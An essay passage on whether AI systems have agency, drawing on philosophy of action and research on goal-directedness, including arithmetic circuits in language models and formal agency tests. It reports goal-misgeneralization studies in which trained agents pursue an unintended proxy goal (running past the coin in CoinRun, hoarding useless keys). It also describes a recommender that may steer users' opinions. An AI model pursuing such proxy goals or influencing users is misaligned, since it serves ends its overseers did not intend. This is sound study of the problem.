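Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how the model Qwen3-4B carries by giving it 10,000 problems that each involved adding three ten-digit numbers. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, which together are worth 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds. On paper, one carries the 1 and writes the 51 in the columns to the right. Wen and colleagues found that the model's internal values vary smoothly with the whole quantity, so they differ between 1.51 and 1.1 even though both carry a 1. The model's wrong digits were typically off by one and tended to occur where this quantity was close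 to a whole number. If the true value is 0.98, a small internal error can take it past 1, and the model then carries a 1 that it shouldn't.

Turing noted that, strictly speaking, no machine jumps from one state to another, because everything moves continuously. This includes the voltages in an adder, but engineers keep the voltages for 0 and 1 so far apart that small disturbances do no harm. Nobody built such a gap into the way Qwen3-4B represents a carry, and training did not produce a reliable one. Yet when the model printed a wrong digit, the correct one could often be recovered from inside it, and Wen and colleagues used this to detect and correct some of its errors.

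A calculator also accepts arithmetic problems in only one form, while a language model can receive the same problem as symbols, computer code or a word problem, and may answer correctly in one form but not another. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied three Llama-3 models and found a compact group of neurons used for all three forms. They then took cases where a model had solved a problem in one form but failed in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful case to the failed one. This corrected most of the wrong answers, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction.

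Naganna and colleagues infer that the failures come from shared machinery in the wrong state, not from separate machinery. Their overlap results support the idea that the machinery is shared. The repairs are harder to interpret because the copied activity comes from layers where the answer is already starting to appear. Copying it may supply a finished answer instead of correcting the model's calculation.

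### Learning something other than what was meant

In all these cases the model learned roughly what people wanted, though by an unexpected method. Training can also produce a system that does something else and still scores perfectly. Langosco and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make actions that led to reward more likely. Researchers in this field call the program an "agent", but that term, like "AI agent", doesn't establish whether the program has agency.

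The experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The player starts on the left and has to get past pits and monsters to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 levels and rewarded it for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. Then they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The network still jumped over the pits and avoided the monsters, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

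During training, running to the end and going to the coin had earned the same reward, so the procedure could not favour one over the other. Similarly, training the small adding machine only on 2 + 3 could not reveal its error on 3 + 2. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the end in as few as 2% of the training levels, the network missed it much less often.

In another of their games, the player used keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest. During training there were more chests than keys, so collecting every key was always sensible. When there were more keys than chests, the network kept collecting keys it could not use. Langosco and colleagues distinguish results like these from ordinary failures, in which a program in a new situation does nothing sensible. Here the skills carried over to the new levels but served a different goal from the intended one.

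It is less clear what the network in CoinRun had learned. "Get to the end" and "keep going right" both fit its behaviour in ordinary levels, but the first attributes more of a goal to it. To say that it wanted to reach the end is a further claim, which would need evidence from levels where going right leads away from the end.

Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher worked examples in which a computer requested the values of two unknown letters and then did a sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model produced the question "What's 6?" before answering. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, Armstrong and colleagues (2023) reported a method that makes a network head for the coin in its new position without any further rewards, so the failure in this game is avoidable. But people can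 look for other goals that fit the training examples only if they first suspect that such goals exist.

### Fixed arithmetic without a specification

After training, a network's parameters stay fixed, and it runs on arithmetic as a calculator does, mostly multiplication and addition. The chips that do this arithmetic contain adders much like the one that gives 1011111. A person could in principle work out GPT-J's next-token probabilities by hand, but at one multiplication a second for each of its six billion parameters, the job would take about 190 years. So if "doing what it was built to do" means obeying physics or carrying out its program, a language model does it as faithfully as any calculator.

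Calculators and language models differ in how fully their makers specify them. The makers of a calculator know which function it should compute before they build it, and they can test the circuit against that function. The makers of a language model specify how to measure its errors on a collection of text. This is a loose specification, because very different functions can score equally well on the training examples and give different outputs for everything else. *Understanding LLMs*, a forum post about research of this kind, calls the phrase "it's like a computer program" an inadequate explanation of how such models work. That is a fair criticism, because the phrase is true of the arithmetic but suggests that somebody wrote down the method.

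People can sometimes work out the method a network has learned after it is trained. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small network to add six-digit numbers and worked out the algorithm it had learned. They copied the learned algorithm into a larger network and trained that network on both addition and subtraction, and it reused the copied part for both. But this is a description of what training happened to produce, and it becomes a standard for the network only if people adopt it as one.

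The wide conclusion depends on the claim that whatever a device does because its makers built it to do so is their act. Langosco and colleagues built a network to reach a coin, but it ran past the coin. Nothing had malfunctioned, and the reward was the one they had chosen. Nobody had built the network to run past coins, so the claim does not cover what it did. A defender of the conclusion can reply that training is a way of building, and that people who train a system are responsible for the results. That is a reasonable view of responsibility. To rule out agency, though, the defender would have to drop the condition that the device was built to do what it did, and argue that nothing people make can act for itself.

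The narrow conclusion still holds, because an output that nobody intended is no better evidence of agency than one that nobody expected. The adding machine trained only on 2 + 3 gives 4.8 for 3 + 2. Nobody intended that answer, but the machine only does two multiplications and an addition.

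## What agency requires, and whether a purpose given by others rules it out

The adding machine that gives 4.8 for 3 + 2 is not an agent, but explaining why requires an account of what agency is. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have proposed several accounts, which all rule out pocket calculators but differ on most systems that are more complicated.

### Acting for reasons

Many philosophers start from the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. Anscombe identified intentional actions as those for which one can ask "Why?" and be given a reason. Someone pumping water may answer that the tank is empty, while someone who sneezes can give a cause but not a reason. Davidson argued that reasons are also causes. In his example, a man flips a switch because he wants light and believes the switch will provide it. He also alerts a prowler he didn't know was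 there. Davidson counted this as one action with several descriptions, and the man is its agent because he intended it under at least one of them. So even a clear case of agency can have results that surprise the agent.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives a version of this account that a machine could in principle meet. An intentional agent can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents a state to bring about or ranks several such states. Behaviour is goal-directed if it adapts to circumstances to reach the same result, as when a driver who finds a road closed takes another. List's definition does not mention consciousness.

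For free will, he adds that the agent must have alternatives to choose from and must control what it does, but he does not require it to be unpredictable. For example, a committee member controls raising her arm if she would have kept it down had she not intended to vote yes, and would still have raised it with that intention in slightly different circumstances.

### Having something at stake

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde object in *Defining Agency* (2009) that most definitions rely on words like "goal" and "action", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. Starting from very simple living things, they argue that an agent must set itself apart from its surroundings, regulate its interactions with them, and do so according to norms that come from its own organisation.

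Their examples show how a system can miss one of these conditions. Gas in a container has no boundary of its own. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother does the warming. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of the tremors, but they serve none of the person's own norms. A bacterium that swims towards its food meets every condition.

An agent can regulate its dealings with the world without supplying the force that moves it. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in almost the same way, but the diver's own muscle movements took them from solid ground into free fall.

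On this account, norms arise because living things are precarious. A bacterium must keep taking in matter and energy or it will fall apart, so some outcomes are bad for it whatever anyone thinks of them. A planet, by contrast, cannot fail to obey the laws of nature. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that non-living things could be agents, but they reject norms that exist only in a designer's judgement. They complain that people usually call a robot an agent just because its parts hold together and it does something useful for an observer or designer. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, simple forerunners of living cells, to human autonomy.

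### Prediction and degrees

The philosopher Daniel Dennett put less weight on how a system is organised inside. People take what he called the intentional stance when they treat something as having beliefs and desires and predict that it will act sensibly on them. He defined an intentional system as anything people can make many useful predictions about in this way. Someone playing against a chess program can often predict its reply by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen.

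List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats success with the intentional stance as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive, but not as what agency consists in. His standard is also stricter, since he would credit a system with choice only if that explained its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives.

Some accounts written with AI in mind avoid a yes-or-no answer. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency:

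- it can accomplish a goal without instructions on how to do so;
- it affects the world without a human in between;
- it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it for a measurable objective;
- it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Someone who uses a search engine for a literature review still has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the review. WebGPT, a language model that can browse the web, does some of that work from a single request, so it has more agency. Chan and colleagues say that factory robots that run for long periods without an operator lack agency, because the robots affect only the product they are making.

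In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) assess agency by seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. On their account, a motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle, has a little, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a room's layout. The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Leonard Dung also distinguish kinds or degrees of agency. Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. Dung's dimensions of agency resemble the four characteristics above, but include acting for reasons.

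### Four devices

The table applies these accounts to four devices. The chess program searches and scores positions, and the language model can browse the web and run code until it finishes a task. Most of the entries come from applying the accounts' conditions to these devices, not from the accounts' authors.

| Device | Acts on beliefs and desires? | Has norms of its own? | Predicted well as an agent? | Degree of agency |
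|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No: it represents no result to aim for | No | No: arithmetic predicts its answers | Almost none |
| Thermostat | Barely: it has one reading and one setting | No: its owner picks the setting | Yes, but its mechanism predicts it just as well | Low: it acts directly, but in only one way |
| Chess program | Arguably: it represents positions and ranks them | No: losing does it no harm | Yes, by an opponent | Moderate: it finds its own means, but affects only the game |
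| Language model with tools | Disputed | No: it does not maintain itself | Often, over many steps | Highest of the four |

All the accounts exclude the calculator for much the same reason. Nothing in it compares how things are with how they should be. If its user presses a wrong key, it adds the wrong numbers, and no part of it works towards the sum the user intended.

A thermostat does make such a comparison. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer and the room may still reach the same temperature. This is very simple goal-directed behaviour, but List thinks people who describe the thermostat as choosing are over-interpreting it. They can explain everything it does as the working of a mechanism.

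He says the same of a chess computer, because one could describe it without mentioning goals, as a rule that takes each position to the next. But he allows in a footnote that anyone who needs the program's scoring to state that rule may not have eliminated choice. This doubt is serious for a program like Samuel's, because nobody could write out its reply to every position, and the short way to state the rule is that it picks the move with the best score.

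List would be readier to accept agency in a system too complex for other explanations to be practical. But he treats explanations only as evidence, so if a language model were an agent, it would not stop being one when researchers finished tracing its circuits. The researchers would just have better evidence about whether it had been an agent all along.

Whether language models have beliefs is harder to settle. Their answers can change with the wording of a question, which suggests that the answers don't come from stable beliefs. But List cites an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that an accurate internal picture of the world could help a model predict text, so training might produce one. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models represent places and dates in ways that stay consistent when the prompt changes. These findings are evidence of representation, but the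 account also requires goals, which need separate evidence.

The accounts disagree most sharply about norms. Barandiaran and colleagues treat a bacterium as a model agent but exclude a program that can defeat any human chess player. Some of the disagreement comes from the accounts' different purposes. Chan and colleagues want to anticipate the harm that AI systems may do, and a system can do harm whether or not it has a stake in the outcome. Biologists who want to know how matter came to act at all have good reason to study self-maintenance. The disagreement bears on the wide conclusion because it raises the question of whether an agent's goals must come from the agent itself.

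### Borrowed meaning

According to the wide conclusion, when a device does what it was built to do, the act is its makers'. Fred Dretske took a similar view of arithmetic in *Machines and the mental* (1985), arguing that we add with calculators but they do not add. A calculator manipulates symbols in an order that suits us, but has no access to what the symbols stand for. He argued that if a symbol's meaning depends on our purposes, that meaning is irrelevant to what the machine itself is doing. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he held that symbols are information only if they have some relevance for whatever is manipulating them.

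This fits a calculator well, because its makers could relabel the keys and display with letters and the circuits would work exactly as before. It fits a thermostat less well, because the part that responds to temperature affects what the thermostat does next, whether or not anyone interprets it. Dretske could answer that this part controls the heating only because people connected it for that purpose, so the explanation still depends on them.

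That answer is weaker for a system that learns its own connections, and Dretske recognised this. In correspondence with Dennett, he wrote that people could in principle create an artefact that acquired meaning of its own, but only by learning from its surroundings. It could not have that meaning when it was made. So Dretske's view supports the wide conclusion for calculators, but not for everything people build.

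The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this makes too much depend on when learning stops. Dretske needed a period in which a state acquires its meaning, followed by one in which the state can be mistaken, and Fodor saw no principled way to decide where the first ends and the second begins. Developers normally fix a language model's parameters before people use it, which does separate the two periods. But the developers choose when to stop training, and stopping does not settle what the model has learned. After the network in CoinRun had finished training, its behaviour in ordinary levels still fitted more than one goal.

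John Searle made a more general argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, which examines the idea that the mind is a program running on the brain. According to *Robot Intentionality III*, a page of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, he reasoned that physics alone does not make anything a symbol. Observers interpret physical processes as symbols and give them meaning, so any meaning in a machine comes from its observers. This argument would apply to trained networks as much as to calculators.

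Searle's argument resembles Kripke's about which function a calculator computes, and has a similar limit. Even if people decide what counts as a symbol, they do not decide what a physical state causes. A state that keeps steering a machine towards the same result, and corrects its course after a disturbance, does so however people interpret it. Searle could still deny that the state means anything to the machine. If he is right, the machine is not an agent on accounts that require beliefs and desires, but this matters much less on accounts that look at what a system can do.

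### Design decisions and start buttons

Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that today's AI systems lack agency because people set their "intentions" from outside. He writes that the outcomes result primarily from design decisions. A chatbot's answers vary because developers deliberately included a random element, and if a system fails to serve its purpose, its makers modify it as they would any other tool.

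Rehak is right that random variation is no sign of agency, but his use of "design decisions" is too broad because it includes errors. Nobody decided that the CoinRun network should run past the coin. Similarly, traffic jams result from decisions about roads, though nobody decides to create them. The fact that makers correct a system does not show that it is only a tool, because employers also correct their staff.

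His conception of agency is also demanding, since it includes an internal representation of the situation, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. He says that digital systems have no internal representations, but the findings about places and dates contradict this. If today's systems do not make conscious decisions, they are not agents in his sense, but that would be true no matter who had set their goals.

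In *The Start Button Problem* (2025), Calderonio makes a different argument, based on how a system starts. The main example is an automated car factory that begins each cycle when a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts and finish a car that differs from the blueprint. Calderonio holds that the robots carried out a program that allowed for adaptation, rather than deciding to adapt, and that none of this would have happened if a person had not pressed the button.

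Calderonio considers the objection that people need triggers too, such as an alarm clock in the morning. He answers that a person can hear the alarm and stay in bed, whereas the factory must go on until it has made a car or failed. He also argues that organisms, unlike algorithms, act without an outside trigger. Programming a machine to refuse some orders would not make it an agent, he adds, because the refusal would express the programmer's will.

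The button explains why the factory is running, but not why the robots made that particular part. A doctor who restarts a patient's heart makes the patient's later actions possible without becoming their author. List compares AI systems waiting for a prompt to hibernating animals, whose agency is temporarily dormant. Calderonio would say that the patient can refuse and the factory cannot. But when he considers a machine that does refuse, he relies on where its will came from, not on the button, so the argument about activation becomes the argument about borrowed purposes.

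His case about responsibility is stronger. A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon knows it may make mistakes and chooses to use it anyway. That is a good reason to blame the commander, and it would still be one if the weapon were an agent. Chan and colleagues therefore treat responsibility and agency separately. They point out that the law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and everyone still accepts that the employee acted.

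### Agency between people

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), think all of these accounts look for agency in the wrong place. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency depends on whether others praise or blame what someone does, demand reasons for it, or recognise a right or a duty to do it. On this view, agency is not a property inside an individual that can be had to a greater or lesser degree. Timaite and Castelle criticise Chan and colleagues for describing an "increasing" agency without defining agency, and warn that companies may use such language to shift blame onto their products.

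The warning deserves attention whatever agency turns out to be, but the theory supports the wide conclusion less than its title suggests. If agency never belongs to an individual in isolation, people do not have it in isolation either, so the theory does not separate them from machines. It also does not make agency depend on who built a device or why, so it allows that a community could come to treat some machines as agents even though people built them.

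Accountability may be necessary for full membership in a society, but it is less plausible as a condition for every kind of agency, because a wild animal that nobody has ever seen can still hunt. Timaite and Castelle could reply that observers are the ones who call this agency. But the observers would be responding to a difference between hunting and falling down a hill that exists whether or not anyone observes it.

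### Dennett's coin machine

Dennett's reply to Dretske and Searle starts with the coin tester in an American drinks machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the tester goes into a state that one might say means "quarter here". Some worthless metal discs put it into the same state, which counts as a mistake only because people wanted the device to detect quarters.

Suppose someone ships the device to Panama. Vending machines cannot distinguish American quarters from Panamanian quarter-balboas dated 1966 to 1984, because American mints struck both from the same stock. If the local soft-drink company selects the device for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the state that used to mean "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa" and an American quarter counts as a fake, even though nothing inside the device has changed.

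Dretske and Searle could accept all this as a plain example of borrowed meaning. Dennett makes the disputed claim that people are more sophisticated devices of the same kind. He imagines someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to guard the sleeping capsule. For four centuries the robot must find energy, avoid danger and deal with competing robots. The sleeping builder cannot guide it, so it has to form its own goals, some of which might horrify the builder.

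Dennett argues that if all the robot's purposes are merely borrowed from the sleeper, then human purposes are borrowed too. He draws on Richard Dawkins's picture of organisms as survival machines for their genes. Natural selection shaped our bodies and brains because they helped genes persist, although we can ignore our genes' persistence and pursue other things. Anyone who accepts that people have real purposes should therefore accept that a purpose can be real even if its source is outside its owner.

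Dennett points out a gap in the comparison. The robot's builder has a purpose in mind, whereas natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. A defender of the wide conclusion can fairly reply that people's purposes are not borrowed, because nobody gave them to people. The story of the genes shows that purposes can arise from a process that has none, but not that one agent can give a purpose to another.

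### Whether a given purpose can be one's own

Sheepdogs are a more direct test of whether a purpose given by others rules out agency. People bred them to herd and train them to do it on command, so a dog that brings in the flock is doing what its breeders and trainer meant it to do. Yet the dog does the herding, and changes direction when a sheep breaks away. A defender of the view that a given purpose rules out agency may answer that the dog descends from animals that already had lives of their own, and that breeders only redirected what was already there.

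That answer shifts the dispute from the source of the dog's purpose to what else the dog has. Even the account given by Barandiaran and colleagues, which excludes all four devices in the table, leaves room for agents that people build on purpose. They describe research on protocells that scientists synthesise in the laboratory. If a chemist built one to repair its own membrane and move towards the substances it needs, and it did so, it would be serving its maker's purpose. But it would fall apart if it failed, so its norms would come from its own organisation, and it would meet their conditions for agency.

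The general claim that a system given a purpose by others cannot have one of its own is therefore false. Being given a purpose is not enough to have one, though, since a calculator's makers gave it a purpose and it pursues nothing. Chai and Railton note that people still specify most of the goals of AI systems, as when a passenger tells a driverless car where to go, but that agency does not require this. Whether a system has a purpose depends on how it uses the goal it was given. A car that finds another route when a road is closed is using the passenger's destination to guide its behaviour, whereas only the people using a calculator pursue its purpose.

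Someone who thinks agents must have something at stake can still deny agency to the car and to a language model with tools. That position is consistent, but it does not depend on who made them or why. A thermostat that came together by accident would have no more to lose than one made in a factory.

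## Which surprises are evidence of agency

Someone who has settled on an account of agency may still have to judge a machine by its behaviour alone. When that behaviour is surprising, they can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in response to new information, to work out how much the surprise should count as evidence of agency.

### Three explanations of a surprise

A machine that produces an unexpected output may be a device that works just as its user thought, in which case the output was a rare event. It may also be a device that the user misunderstood, for example because it has a fault or follows a rule the user had never seen, or it may be an agent.

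The user starts by giving each explanation a prior probability, which is how likely it seemed before the output appeared. The user also estimates how likely the output would be if that explanation were true. Multiplying the two numbers, then dividing by the total for all three explanations, gives the new or posterior probability. Here is the calculation with made-up numbers:

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the output | Product | Posterior |
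|---|---|---|---|---|
| A device as the user understood it | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 8% |
| A device the user misunderstood | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00090 | 83% |
| An agent | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00010 | 9% |

The surprise raises the probability of an agent from 1% to 9%, so it is some evidence of agency. But the probability rose only because the output was so unlikely under the user's original understanding of the device. A misunderstood device was nine times as probable as an agent before the surprise and still is, because the output was equally likely under both explanations.

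A more startling output would hardly change this. If the device as the user understood it had only a one in a billion chance of producing the output, the probability of that explanation would fall to almost zero, leaving the misunderstood device at 90% and the agent at 10%. With these priors, surprise alone can never raise the probability of an agent above 10%. People can therefore learn from a surprise that they were wrong about a machine without learning how they were wrong. If Nate Silver is right, Kasparov drew the wrong conclusion from a surprise when he mistook the effect of a bug in Deep Blue for a sign of deeper intelligence.

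Different priors would give different percentages, but the output would still leave the ratio between the probabilities of a misunderstood device and an agent unchanged. That ratio changes only if the output is more likely under one explanation than the other. If an agent would produce the output one time in ten instead of one time in a hundred, the same calculation puts the probability of an agent at about 50%. The output is then better evidence of agency because an agent is more likely to produce it, even though it is slightly less surprising to the user, with a surprisal of about 9.0 bits instead of 9.8.

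### Unpredictable steps towards a predictable result

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, has used chess to explain what people expect of an agent. A weaker player cannot foresee a chess master's moves, since anyone who could would play just as well, but can be confident that the master will win. If the weaker player gives each of the master's 40 moves a one in four chance, the moves carry 80 bits of surprisal in total. If the same player gives the master a 99% chance of winning, the win carries about 0.01 bits.

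*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) quotes Flint's definition of an optimising system as one that reliably ends up in one of a few target states. This definition helps to separate an agent from a misunderstood device. We have reason to expect a machine's odd moves to add up to a win if we know that it plays to win and is good at chess, but not if we know only that it has some unknown fault.

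Unpredictable steps towards a predictable end are not enough to show agency. Few people could foresee the steps that the Collatz rule takes from 27, but anyone who knows the rule's record expects the sequence to end at 1, even if someone changes the number halfway through. Yet nobody thinks that a calculator running the rule is trying to reach 1. The rule seems to lead to 1 from every positive whole number, whether or not anything depends on getting there. A more informative test is to move the target and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

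Imagine a robot that comes to ten junctions, where it can turn left or right. Before each one, an experimenter tosses a coin to decide on which side to put a target. The robot turns towards the target all ten times. A robot that seeks the target but makes the wrong turn 5% of the time would do this with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

while one that turns at random would do it with probability

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

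The result is about 613 times as likely under goal-seeking as under random turning. Someone who first thought random turning was 99 times as probable as goal-seeking should now think goal-seeking is about six times as probable as random turning.

How surprising a robot's turns are does not show whether it is seeking a target. To someone who expects random turns, every possible series of ten turns carries exactly 10 bits of surprisal. Ten turns towards the target are therefore just as surprising as a particular series of five turns towards it and five away. But the first series is strong evidence for goal-seeking, while the second counts about 4,000 to 1 against it, because a goal-seeker that errs only 5% of the time would hardly ever produce that series.

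### A rival that ten junctions cannot rule out

The figure of 613 compares goal-seeking only with random turning. Suppose the target is a lamp, and the robot has a light sensor on each side and wiring that turns it towards the brighter side. If this simple target-follower also errs 5% of the time, it has the same 0.60 chance of making ten correct turns as a goal-seeking robot. The experimenter therefore cannot tell the two robots apart from the ten turns, and ten thousand more junctions of the same kind would not help.

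The experimenter needs a situation in which a target-follower and a route-finding robot would behave differently. One possibility is a junction where the turn towards the lamp leads to a dead end and the other turn reaches the lamp by a longer route. The target-follower turns towards the lamp, except for occasional errors, while a robot that can work out a route turns away. One turn away favours route-finding by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. Three such turns favour it by 6,859 to 1, which is much stronger evidence than the ten ordinary junctions gave against random turning.

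The experimenter could also cover the lamp after the robot has seen it, to see whether it keeps looking. Or they could swap the connections to the wheels, so that the signal for a left turn produces a right turn. A target-follower with fixed wiring would then keep turning away from the lamp, while a robot that could learn from its failures would start sending the opposite signal.

A robot that passed all these tests might still be following rules, if its makers had given it a map and a method of comparing routes. But those rules would use a record of where the lamp was to choose whatever turns led there, so the robot would still be pursuing the lamp, even if we could explain how. Even the target-follower shows a little goal-directed behaviour, since it keeps approaching the lamp when someone moves it. The tests show how wide a range of obstacles a system can deal with, but not whether it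 has anything at stake, which some accounts of agency also require.

### Comparing an agent with a device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this kind of comparison into a general test. We can describe a system as a device, by stating how it responds to each situation, or as an agent, by naming a goal and assuming that the system mostly does whatever serves that goal best. The test gives the two kinds of description equal priors and uses Bayes' rule to find which predicts the system's behaviour better.

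Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle could respond only to its own last move and to what was in the cell in front of it. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, and so about 280 trillion different rules. As an agent, it could have any of four goals, one for each balloon. The test allowed for errors under both descriptions, so the triangle did not have to be perfect to count as an agent. The odds below follow from the probabilities they reported:

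| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have done | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

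The roundabout path to the blue balloon was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct path to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach. A system without the goal of reaching it would be unlikely to get there, even by a poor route.

The random path was the hardest to predict. Even under the better description, it had about 2 bits of surprisal per step, the same as a choice among four equally likely directions. But the test gave the triangle only an 8% chance of being an agent, because assuming it had a goal did not make its moves any easier to predict.

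The path along the walls looks more purposeful, as if the triangle wanted to avoid them, but Orseau and colleagues point out that this impression fades once the observer knows the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They treat a thermostat as a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's network for suggesting moves is much simpler to describe by its goal, even without any search. A mechanical description would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state.

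The test's result depends on which descriptions of agents and devices the observer includes. On one path, the triangle seemed to head for the magenta balloon, then changed course and went to the green one. Orseau and colleagues let their agents change goals occasionally, and the test favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to 1. When agents had to keep one goal throughout, the same path favoured a device by about a trillion to 1. The list of devices matters just as much. None of them could detect a balloon from a distance, so the list did not include a device that simply steered towards a visible balloon. The test therefore ruled out many devices without comparing the agent with the kind that caused the problem at the ten junctions.

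An observer can't avoid the problem by including every possible device either. Orseau and colleagues also considered a version that covers everything a computer program could do and gives shorter programs higher priors. But a program can contain a general method for pursuing goals, together with a particular goal. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most about the length of that method, which limits the difference between the two kinds of description. The researchers suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. This restores more of the difference, but makes the answer depend on how much calculation an observer can do.

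### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues make two objections to the test. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is so simple that naming a goal cannot shorten the description. The test is also based only on what the system actually does, so it can count an accident as a purpose. Their example is a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as anything could, but it would not change to fit a wider pipe.

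They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. To illustrate this, they describe a mouse in the middle of three squares, with ice on the floor. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

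0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Choosing left becomes the better option, with a chance of 0.70. A mouse that has had enough trials to learn about the change, and that wants the cheese, will start choosing left. A clockwork mouse that always goes right will carry on as before, although nobody could have told the two apart on the original ice.

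A further experiment can identify which result the mouse is after. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If it still adapts to reach the right-hand square, the square matters to it for some other reason. Kenton and colleagues turned such experiments into a procedure for identifying which parts of a system are decisions and which are goals. They proved that it gives the right answer under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available option.

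Researchers can use the definition to detect influence that nobody intended. Some researchers had proposed that an online content recommender should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers would usually build such a model from records of past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the model would be different, and so would the system's choices. On their definition, the system may still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

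If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat alone as an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat for such a heater, so they do count the thermostat together with the process that created it. They treat most networks trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Training would have produced a different network if actions had had different effects, but the finished network has fixed parameters and generally won't adapt.

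This partly supports the wide conclusion for simple devices, because much of their apparent purpose does come from their makers. But the definition excludes the thermostat because it can't adapt, not because somebody built it. Fixed parameters don't always prevent adaptation. A chess program can respond to each new position while its rules stay the same, and a language model can try another tool when it reads that one has stopped working. Such responses meet the definition if they track changes in what the system's actions do.

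Kenton and colleagues also describe cases where their procedure fails. If a person and a robot helper share a goal, it treats them as a single agent. If the experimenter leaves the real goal out of the model, it may identify one of that goal's causes as the goal. The procedure also needs experiments on every part of the system, which are much easier to run in a simulation than on a machine in use.

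### Scoring behaviour against a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the procedure's result depends on how people draw the system. Someone must mark some parts of the model as mechanisms, such as the rule that governs the ice, but the definition does not specify which parts. The procedure finds an agent in one diagram and none in another, though both show essentially the same mouse. They also propose replacing the yes-or-no answer with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

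The score measures how much better someone can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a certain goal. In outline, the calculation goes like this:

1. Choose a goal that the system might have, such as getting the cheese.
2. For each level of success, work out the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This avoids assuming anything about the system except its goal and its skill.
3. Find which of these patterns best predicts what the system actually does.
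4. Subtract how well someone could have predicted its choices by treating every option as equally likely.

For example, take a mouse that can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The pattern that predicts it best also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

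A prediction that treats both directions as equally likely scores ln ½ ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19 (0.28 bits), is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69 (1 bit). MEG is therefore a reduction in surprisal. The more goal-directed the mouse is, the less its choices surprise an observer who knows the goal.

A system scores zero if it chooses at random or cannot affect the result. The score does not depend on the units used to measure success. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success.

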